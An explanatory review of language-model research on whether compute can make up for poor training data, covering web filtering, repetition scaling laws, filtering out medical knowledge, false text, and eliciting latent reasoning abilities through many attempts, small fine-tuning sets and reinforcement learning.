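Whether more compute can make up for poor training data depends on what is wrong with the data. Suppose a model answers medical questions badly. Its training data may have contained good medical pages scattered among adverts and spam, almost no medical text, or plenty of medical text that gave false answers. The model would fail the same test in all three cases, but more compute would help more in some than in others.

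### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied dilution by asking whether developers would need to filter web text at all if compute were unlimited. They judged each dataset D by its best achievable loss:

L*(D) = the lowest loss that a model trained on D can reach, at any size and after any amount of training.

Unlike a compute multiplier, L* measures how much a model can learn from the dataset, regardless of how much compute that takes. To estimate it, Mohri and colleagues kept increasing model size and training length until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute.

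They couldn't do this with the whole of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples, or pools, of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of it. They trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pool is a small stand-in for the web, so a model trained many times over on a 670-million-token pool is like a future model that has used up the whole web and has to start repeating it.

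On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters, all taken from the process that produced DCLM.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without many duplicated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
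| English | Documents that a classifier recognizes as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and some similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

Mohri and colleagues measured every model's loss on the same three text collections, so the losses are comparable. Two of the collections are filtered web text and the third is synthetic. A model trained on the raw pool therefore had to predict text much cleaner than most of its training data.

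The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six datasets with little compute but the best with the most compute. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the pool showed no sign of catching up with those trained on the four more loosely filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the pool. From 330 million parameters upwards, the pool overtook all five filtered sets once training had gone on long enough, and did so sooner with larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool.

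Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, since the original 14 million may seem too few for a fair comparison. A large enough model, trained for long enough, still did better with the pool than with DCLM-Baseline. Scores on three easy benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

### Why a filtered dataset loses in the end

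A filtered dataset is smaller, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. A run of 11 billion tokens goes through the whole pool about 16 times, the RefinedWeb version about 126 times and the original DCLM-Baseline version nearly 800 times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what such repetition is worth. They found that training for several epochs helps, but that the returns diminish after about four. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

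equivalent fresh tokens = U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−R/k))),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and k is a constant fitted to the results. However long the training, the total can't exceed U × (1 + k).

An invented example shows how this produces a crossing point. Suppose k is 15, a filter keeps 13 per cent of a pool, and each token it keeps is worth five average tokens from the pool. The table gives the value of the text in units of one fresh pool.

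| Training tokens, in passes through the pool | Value of the unfiltered pool | Value of the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 10.4 |

The filtered set is four times as useful as the pool at first. Once training has covered as many tokens as ten passes through the pool, the model can learn almost nothing more from the filtered set but can still learn a lot from the pool.

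In this example, the filter keeps 13 per cent of the tokens, so the filtered dataset would stay ahead permanently only if each kept token were worth more than 1 ÷ 0.13, or 7.7, average tokens from the pool. If the rejected text were worthless but harmless, each kept token would be worth 7.7 average tokens, and the two datasets would perform equally well in the end. The pool's lead in the real experiments therefore suggests that the filters had rejected some useful text.

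Small models never reach the crossing point because junk does more than slow their training. Common junk can also crowd out rarer useful text, much as common tasks crowded out rare ones in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Mohri and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple linear model. Once that model is large enough to represent every pattern in the data, the only error left is random noise.

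### When repetition starts to do harm

In the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Several studies from 2026 revise this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that the loss can rise again. The model starts to overfit, which means that it learns accidental details of its training text that don't help with new text. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty for this:

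L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

As before, N is the number of parameters, and P is another fitted constant. Repeated text still reduces the third term, but the last term grows with every extra pass and with the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of unique text. In the most detailed version of the law, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the new law by training a model with the settings it predicted would be best, and comparing it with one based on the law from Muennighoff and colleagues. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Muennighoff law gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.73, against 19.34 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower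 is better.) When data is scarce, a developer may therefore gain more by enlarging the model than by repeating the text more times.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) kept the assumption that repetition gradually loses its value, but let the limit on its total value depend on the model and the amount of data. By their fitted formula, at 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition can add at most about 19 datasets' worth of value for a model with 14 million parameters, and about 4 for one with 600 million. They conclude that the common advice to stop at four epochs holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should repeat less. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because their largest model had 600 million parameters.

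Paraphrasing the training text instead of repeating it helped most with small models and small datasets. Qin and colleagues predict that it would not help models with 7 billion or more parameters. They tested paraphrases from one small model, so other kinds of synthetic data may still help at that size.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, that a shortage of unique text harms larger models more than smaller ones. This helps explain why larger models reached the crossing point sooner in the filtering experiments. They have more capacity to absorb the pool's low-quality text, and they gain less from repeating a small filtered set.

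But developers can reduce the damage from repetition. The usual method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so makes it harder for a model to memorize details. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. Xu and colleagues used stronger weight decay and better-tuned training to reduce the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 with 100 million unique tokens. Hiding random words in some of the training text helped further, about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text would, but it required extra compute.

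Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model, but only between 0.1 and 0.5. Stronger weight decay might have helped most on the filtered sets, because the models repeated those sets most often. The pool might then have needed more compute to overtake them.

### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token pool to see how bad text has to be before it does lasting harm. For the first, they made up 10,000 meaningless words of three to eight random letters and joined them into documents in random order. For the second, they took web pages that weren't in the pool and shuffled the words of each page.

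Both kinds hurt the 15-million-parameter model but did less damage to larger ones. With random strings, larger models came close to the loss they reached on the pool alone. Adding a small amount, equal to 20 per cent of the pool, slightly improved the result. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings may have reduced overfitting, or may have helped because they resembled real text in having words of normal length separated by spaces.

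After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. In that case, the loss was still falling when training ended. A shuffled page loses its grammar but keeps its words. A page about France will still mention Paris, so a model can learn that the two are connected.

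The model trained with shuffled pages did lose its advantage on the first token of a document, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to avoid this. Before the first token, nothing indicates whether the words will be in order, so the model's prediction has to allow for both possibilities. After a few words, there is usually enough text to distinguish the two cases, and the model can predict accordingly.

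This fits the earlier finding that a special token at the start of useful biographies greatly reduced the harm from junk ones. Junk does little lasting damage if the model is large enough and can recognize it. Random letters and shuffled pages are both easy to recognize, so these experiments don't show how more convincing junk would affect a model.

### Would unfiltered text win at full scale?

A pool of 670 million tokens is about 360,000 times smaller than the full 240 trillion. Mohri and colleagues tested whether the result depends on scale by repeating the comparison on pools of up to 10 billion tokens, with RefinedWeb as the only filtered alternative.

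For a model with 1 billion parameters, the 670-million-token pool beat RefinedWeb after about one pass, a pool of 2 billion tokens after three passes and a pool of 10 billion after ten. A pool 15 times larger thus required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while the 80-million-parameter model had no crossing point at 10 billion tokens. When a run ended before the curves crossed, the researchers estimated the crossing point by extending the loss curve.

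They then used these points to predict how much compute it would take for the full 240 trillion tokens to beat RefinedWeb. One prediction assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, the ratio they give for the model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four epochs. Both give roughly 10³⁰ FLOP.

The two calculations agree on the compute but describe very different models. With 600 tokens per parameter, the 6ND formula gives

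N = √(10³⁰ ÷ (6 × 600)) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³,

or about 17 trillion parameters. That model would train on 10¹⁶ tokens, which is more than 40 passes through the pool. With four epochs, the model would train on 9.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, and

N = 10³⁰ ÷ (6 × 9.6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴,

or about 170 trillion parameters. More than 40 passes is far beyond what Qin and colleagues would recommend for even a medium-sized model, and nobody has trained an ordinary language model with 170 trillion parameters.

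The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both lines fit their points very closely, but each has at most five points, one per model size, and both rely on the same measured crossings. The largest pool tested was 24,000 times smaller than the one in the prediction. The 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point on the largest pool tested after about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and 10³⁰ is more than a billion times as much. A small error in the slope would change the prediction by several orders of magnitude.

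Some features of the full crawl may not show up in small samples either. Copies of the same page are common in the full crawl but rarely end up together in a small random sample. Removing near-duplicates from another dataset's 15 trillion tokens of English web text left only 3.7 trillion. The full crawl therefore contains much less unique text than its size suggests. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion. They also say they didn't test synthetic data, mixture-of-experts designs or later stages of training. If synthetic data adds to the supply of good text, it would push the crossing point further away.

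Even if 10³⁰ FLOP is right, unfiltered text would only match the best result from RefinedWeb for a model of the same size at that point. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching 10³⁰ would take about 2,000 times as much compute. They cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a tenth of what is needed. At the growth rate this implies, training runs would reach 10³⁰ about two years later.

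The direction matters more here than the exact figure. The experiments show convincingly that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows relative to the supply of text, but they don't show that it will ever be best to leave the full web unfiltered.

### Choosing a filter to suit the budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that filtering should depend on compute. They criticized developers for ranking examples by quality and then choosing a cut-off without considering how long the model would train. Working with models that learn from pairs of images and captions, they estimated how useful each band of quality would be and how the bands would perform when mixed. They used these estimates to predict the best cut-off for a given compute budget, and found that the best filter was looser when the budget was larger.

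This is why the evidence for filtering doesn't contradict the evidence against it. The 12-fold multiplier for newer datasets comes from runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which need only a few billion tokens. A developer can find that many high-quality tokens without repeating any, and so has no reason to accept worse ones.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a very large training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens. If RefinedWeb's moderate filter kept 13 per cent of the full crawl, it would leave 31 trillion. That is nearly enough, as the model would go through the text about 1.3 times. DCLM-Baseline, which is filtered more strictly, has 3.8 trillion tokens, so the same model would have to go through it about 11 times. A strictly filtered dataset that is excellent for a small run is therefore a poor choice as the only source of text for a very large one.

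Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run need even more text. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would cover about 220 trillion tokens, or seven passes through the text that would remain after filtering by RefinedWeb's rules. But the model would have fewer than 400 billion parameters instead of 2 trillion, and junk text harms smaller models more. Choosing a smaller model therefore increases the need for looser filtering, but also the harm it does.

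Developers can repeat the best text more often than the rest, instead of just keeping or discarding each document. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided web text into six bands of quality and trained models on different mixtures of them. They compared two models with 850 million parameters, one trained on the best 5 per cent of the text about 16 times and the other about 10 times. The two had similar losses early on, but the one with more repetition improved more slowly later and finished with a higher loss.

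Liu and colleagues used such results to build a formula that predicts loss from the mixture, model size and amount of training. Its predictions were off by 0.15 per cent on average in tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens. According to the formula, a 2.5-billion-parameter model should get half of its training tokens from the best 5 per cent of the text, 49 per cent from the next 15 per cent and only 1 per cent from the band below that. The model trained on this mixture had a lower loss than those trained on four other mixtures.

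At this scale, the best mixture still left out most of the web. All of the preset mixtures excluded the worst fifth of the text, so the study doesn't test the claim that even the worst text eventually helps.

### When the text is missing

Extra training can make up for a low concentration of useful text, because the model still trains on that text occasionally. If the data contains none of it, more training won't supply it.

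Researchers who want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models have measured this effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for such knowledge. They tried to produce models that knew little medicine but were otherwise normal, including in the neighbouring field of biology.

Most filters accept or reject whole documents. Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, since an otherwise unrelated article may contain a few medical sentences. They used an existing language model to help label a sample of tokens as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it over FineWeb-Edu. They then filtered the medical tokens in one of two ways. In loss masking, the model can still read medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with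 a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. To express the damage in terms of compute, Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to match it.

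For the largest model, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, while removing individual tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on multiple-choice medical exams. Their free answers to health questions were often irrelevant or repetitive, and were judged far less correct than the unfiltered model's.

The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one. If the largest model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of that compute would have only about 20 million parameters, fewer than any model in the series. The difference between 30 and 7,000 is still too large for this to change the conclusion.

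The slowdown grew with the size of the model, because the unfiltered models learned more medicine as they grew and the filtered ones learned much less. With diluted text, by contrast, larger models closed the gap between unfiltered and filtered data. The unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model is very small, but to match it on medical text, a developer using the filtered data would need more than 7,000 times its compute. That is over 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or almost nine times what it took to train GPT-3.

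Removing medical text from the training data also slightly lowered the models' scores on biology questions, but not their scores in other sciences or the humanities. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that reduced medical ability equally, filtering individual tokens harmed biology less than filtering whole documents. This makes sense, since removing a whole document also removes its non-medical sentences.

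In real datasets, text that seems absent may only be diluted. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from the few words of it quoted in some of its English training documents. Filters also leave traces of the text they are meant to remove. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a removed subject from the few examples that slip through. If so, the slowdown would grow with scale up to a point and then shrink. Their models were too small to show whether this happens.

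### Can later training put the missing knowledge back?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long such a gap lasts. They removed the 8 to 9 per cent of documents related to a sensitive area of biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. These models did poorly on questions about the subject but had no visible loss of general knowledge.

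O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. After about 300 million tokens, the models' scores were still low. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, because the model still has the knowledge. A filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

The experiment doesn't show how much training would be enough. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05 per cent of the amount used in pretraining. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could restore a removed subject by adding the missing text later, at much lower cost than training a new model. When text is missing, it is more economical to add it than to use more compute on the data that lacks it.

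A model can also use knowledge it hasn't memorized. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. They had learned to read scientific text and draw conclusions from it, and lacked only the specific facts. A model that scores low on questions from memory can therefore still score high when it has access to documents or a search engine.

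### When the text is false

Some text is worse than useless because models learn wrong answers from it. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a model that reads many times that the capital of France is Copenhagen, and they expect the model to learn that. A larger model would learn it more reliably, because the sentence looks like any other statement about a capital city.

They make the point more precise with a simple theory in which a large, well-trained model answers by a kind of vote. Each training example counts in proportion to its similarity to the question. If p is the share of the vote for the right answer, the model gives that answer with probability p. Now suppose a filter keeps a share r of the right examples and a share w of the wrong ones. The probability becomes

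p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × w).

Filtering helps only if the share of wrong examples the filter keeps (w) is smaller than the share of right examples it keeps (r). Suppose a filter keeps half of the right examples and a tenth of the wrong ones. If the model was right 90 per cent of the time, filtering raises the figure to 98 per cent. If it was right 30 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 68 per cent. The formula doesn't include the amount of training, and training on the same examples again doesn't change the vote.

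Most quality filters select text by style, language or repetition, which are poor indicators of truth. Such a filter may remove true and false statements at the same rate, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. A very strict filter could make things worse by removing nearly all the examples that support the right answer.

How much this matters depends on how common false text is. Mohri and colleagues ran a small check with questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam. They searched Common Crawl for documents that shared rare keywords with each question. They then asked GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, whether each document supported the correct answer, contradicted it or did neither. The figures are averages per question.

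| Subject | Supporting documents | Contradicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, though most documents did neither. This is reassuring for exam questions of this kind. But people who write about rare technical terms usually know something about them, so the check covers the subjects where false text is least likely. The ratio could be very different for popular myths, health advice and conspiracy theories. Even when the average ratio is high, most of the documents on some individual questions could be wrong.

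Models don't always learn falsehoods from false text, either. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding deliberately false documents about the removed subject. They expected the models to do worse on questions about it, but the filtered models often did slightly better. They suspect that the models learned the subject's vocabulary from these documents, which made the answers to multiple-choice questions easier to guess. The false statements were also written separately and didn't form a consistent alternative. In the Copenhagen example, every false sentence gives the same wrong answer, which may be why it is effective.

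### What this means for the three claims

Diluted text fits the middle claim, that better data produces an ability which more compute on the old data would also have produced. The extra compute must go into a larger model as well as longer training, and training on the full web may take thousands of times more compute than any laboratory can afford today. But Mohri and colleagues measured average loss, so a particular rare skill could need more or less compute than this.

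Cases where text on a subject is missing nearly support the claim that no amount of compute on the old data would be enough. The measured slowdown is finite, but it grows with scale, and part of the remaining improvement is probably just better prediction of ordinary English in medical articles. Cases where false text outnumbers true text and looks the same as it do support the claim.

Filtering can remove kinds of text that were only diluted in the original pool. The English filter discarded more than 70 per cent of the pool, and a model trained on the rest would have little chance of learning other languages. The comparison would not show this, because the researchers measured the losses on English text. If a developer chooses a filter by its results on a few tests, the model may need much less compute to reach a given score on them but lose abilities that the tests don't measure.

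## Did the earlier model lack the ability, or only fail to show it?

When researchers remove medical text from a training set, they know why the finished model does badly on medical questions, but for most older models, testers have only a low score. That isn't enough to test the middle claim, which is false if the older model had the ability all along.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, tested straight after pretraining, solves 34.5 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with one attempt at each. With 256 attempts at each, it solves 96.2 per cent at least once. Both figures come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A normal test, with one attempt per problem, would suggest that the model can't solve about two-thirds of these problems, even though it can produce a correct answer to nearly all of them.

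A model can fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. Pretraining teaches it to continue text, so it may ramble or give its answer in a form that the marking program can't read. It may answer immediately when it needed to work through the problem, or it may find the right method only occasionally. An ability that a model has but rarely shows is called latent, and researchers have several ways to look for latent abilities.

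### Many attempts at each question

The simplest way is to ask the same question many times. The measure pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so testers run a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each question,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If a model gets 2 out of 10 attempts right, its pass@3 on that question is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent. Testers then average over all the questions.

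A larger k, meaning more attempts at each problem, is more likely to show rare successes. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. For a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 12 per cent. So a run of failures doesn't prove that the ability is absent. After 256 failures in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent.

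Lucky guesses are the main problem with this method. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 contest. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those the model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one for 5 of 6.

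Such checks are difficult because a model can make mistakes and still reach the right answer. One solution that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so although the model's method was sound, its success was partly luck. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports worse cases, in which models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning and probably relied on shortcuts that don't generalize. Programming problems give more reliable results because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

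### What can a thousand examples teach?

Testers can also fine-tune the model on a small set of examples. If a few hundred solved problems are enough for it to succeed where it had failed, the model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed. Two projects from early 2025 made this argument about mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Google model write out its reasoning for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the rest to cover 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

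They also used a technique they call budget forcing to control how long the finished model reasoned. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program prevented it and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work.

For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. The solutions came from people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. The researchers selected solutions that explained the difficult steps at length and checked intermediate results.

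| Starting model and fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tests in the s1 project* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no further training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, with 1,000 s1 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| *Tests in the LIMO project* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no further training | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
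| The same, with 817 LIMO examples | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| The same, with 100,000 NuminaMath examples | 6.5% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| The same, with 114,000 OpenThoughts examples | 50.2% | 80.6% | 42.9% |

The two projects report scores ten points apart for the original model on AIME 2024. One used the model's single most likely answer to each problem, and the other averaged over 16 random attempts. The test has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems. The gains from fine-tuning are much larger, but small differences between the fine-tuned models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

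Both teams conclude that pretraining had already supplied the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues write that their fine-tuning "just activates it", and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this reading of the s1 result. Ye and colleagues propose more generally that a few good demonstrations are enough when a model already has the knowledge and can reason at length.

The small amount of training supports the view that the earlier model had the ability but failed to show it. Fine-tuning s1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, estimated in the same way as for gpt-oss-20b. Pretraining a model of this size on just one trillion tokens takes about 19,000 times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues also left wrong answers in their data, and their automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions correct. Examples that are wrong nearly half the time teach mathematics poorly, but they can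 still show a model how to work through a problem.

An experiment in *LIMO* supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on either 500 easy problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 or 500 past AIME problems. The model scored 51.5 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on the harder set, 16 points more than after training on the easy set. The easy set must therefore have produced a score of around 35 per cent, twice what the model scored without fine-tuning. Easy problems contain little of the mathematics that a contest requires, so the model probably benefited mainly from the long, careful style of the solutions.

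More examples don't necessarily help. Fine-tuning on all 59,000 of the s1 examples gave 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with 1,000. Fine-tuning on the NuminaMath examples, which have shorter solutions, made the model worse than before. An evaluator who had tried only NuminaMath would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. A failed attempt to elicit an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, as is a failed test.

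### The same examples for a weaker model

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Researchers can distinguish this from elicitation by fine-tuning a weaker model on the same examples. If the examples teach the ability, the weaker model should improve too. An untrained network is a poor control because 817 examples are too few to teach it language, so it would fail any contest problem.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same design and number of parameters, on the LIMO examples. It scored 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 per cent on MATH500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 per cent for the newer model. They attribute the difference to better pretraining data, especially mathematics and code. The comparison can't separate the effects of that data's quality from those of its quantity.

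The failed transfer to Qwen1.5 shows that the examples were not sufficient on their own, but not that Qwen2.5 already had the whole ability. Qwen2.5 may have had the necessary knowledge and learned from the examples how to use it. Alibaba had also post-trained the starting model, possibly on solved mathematics problems, so what the model already had may not have come from pretraining alone.

The LIMO model also did better on tasks unlike its training examples. Its score on problems from a 2024 Chinese school competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent, although none of the examples was in Chinese. It also improved on GPQA, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, but gained only 3.7 points on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems. Across ten tests, its average gain over the original model was 22.9 points. The paper's headline figure of 40.5 points compares LIMO with the model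 that training on NuminaMath had made worse.

Both projects used past AIME problems, so some of the gain on AIME 2024 probably comes from training on problems of the same form. The Qwen2.5 models were also released after that contest, and their training data may include its questions, but this can't explain why the same model did so much better after fine-tuning.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama didn't

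Reinforcement learning can also bring out an ability. It reinforces a model's own successful attempts and, unlike the s1 and LIMO examples, supplies no solutions from a stronger model.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B after identical reinforcement learning. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

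Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, even before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, showed most of them more often than the small Llama but still rarely abandoned a failing approach, so greater size didn't fully make up for whatever was missing from the training.

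To test whether the habits mattered, the team fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been prompted to show the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every demonstration ended in a wrong answer. When the demonstrations contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. The improvement therefore came from the habits, not from correct answers or extra length.

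These demonstrations came from the game itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They used a language model to find documents that showed the four habits in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and to rewrite each one as a question, a line of thought and an answer. They did the same with a control set of documents that showed few of the habits. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Under reinforcement learning, Llama trained on the first set improved about as much as Qwen, while Llama trained on the control set improved little.

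This is among the clearest evidence that curated data can affect a later ability. The control had the same amount of text, the same subject and the same rewriting model, so only the habits differed. One pass through 8.3 million tokens takes a model of this size about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is very little compute. But the experiment covers only one game and two small models, and it doesn't rule out that Llama would have risen above 30 per cent with more reinforcement learning.

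### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Many recent models score as well as they do partly because of reinforcement learning. If this training only makes existing successes more frequent, the models already had the abilities they show afterwards. But if it adds abilities, a large gain after training is little evidence of what a model could do before.

The usual training method makes the first possibility plausible. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets the weight

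Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all 8 fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It can learn only from successes that it already produces at least occasionally.

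Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after such training. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per question, but the base models usually caught up, and often did better, when given tens or hundreds of attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average score for one attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent, but pass@128 falls from about 96 to 50 per cent.

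On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods make a model more reliable without extending what it can do. But they found that distillation can extend it, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

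That contrast makes the s1 and LIMO results harder to interpret, because their examples also came partly from stronger models. The distilled DeepSeek models trained on about 800,000 examples, so a thousand examples may elicit an ability the model already has, while hundreds of thousands may teach a new one. The published scores for s1 and LIMO are for single attempts, which aren't enough to tell whether the training elicited the ability or taught it.

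The detailed results are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion. On MATH500, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. On a harder set of 821 problems, three of the six were slightly above it and three slightly below. A clear decline appeared only when training continued for longer:

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
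|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model improved by 16 points on its 2,000 training problems but by only 3 on new ones. It was increasingly fitting those training problems, which may be why it solved fewer of the others.

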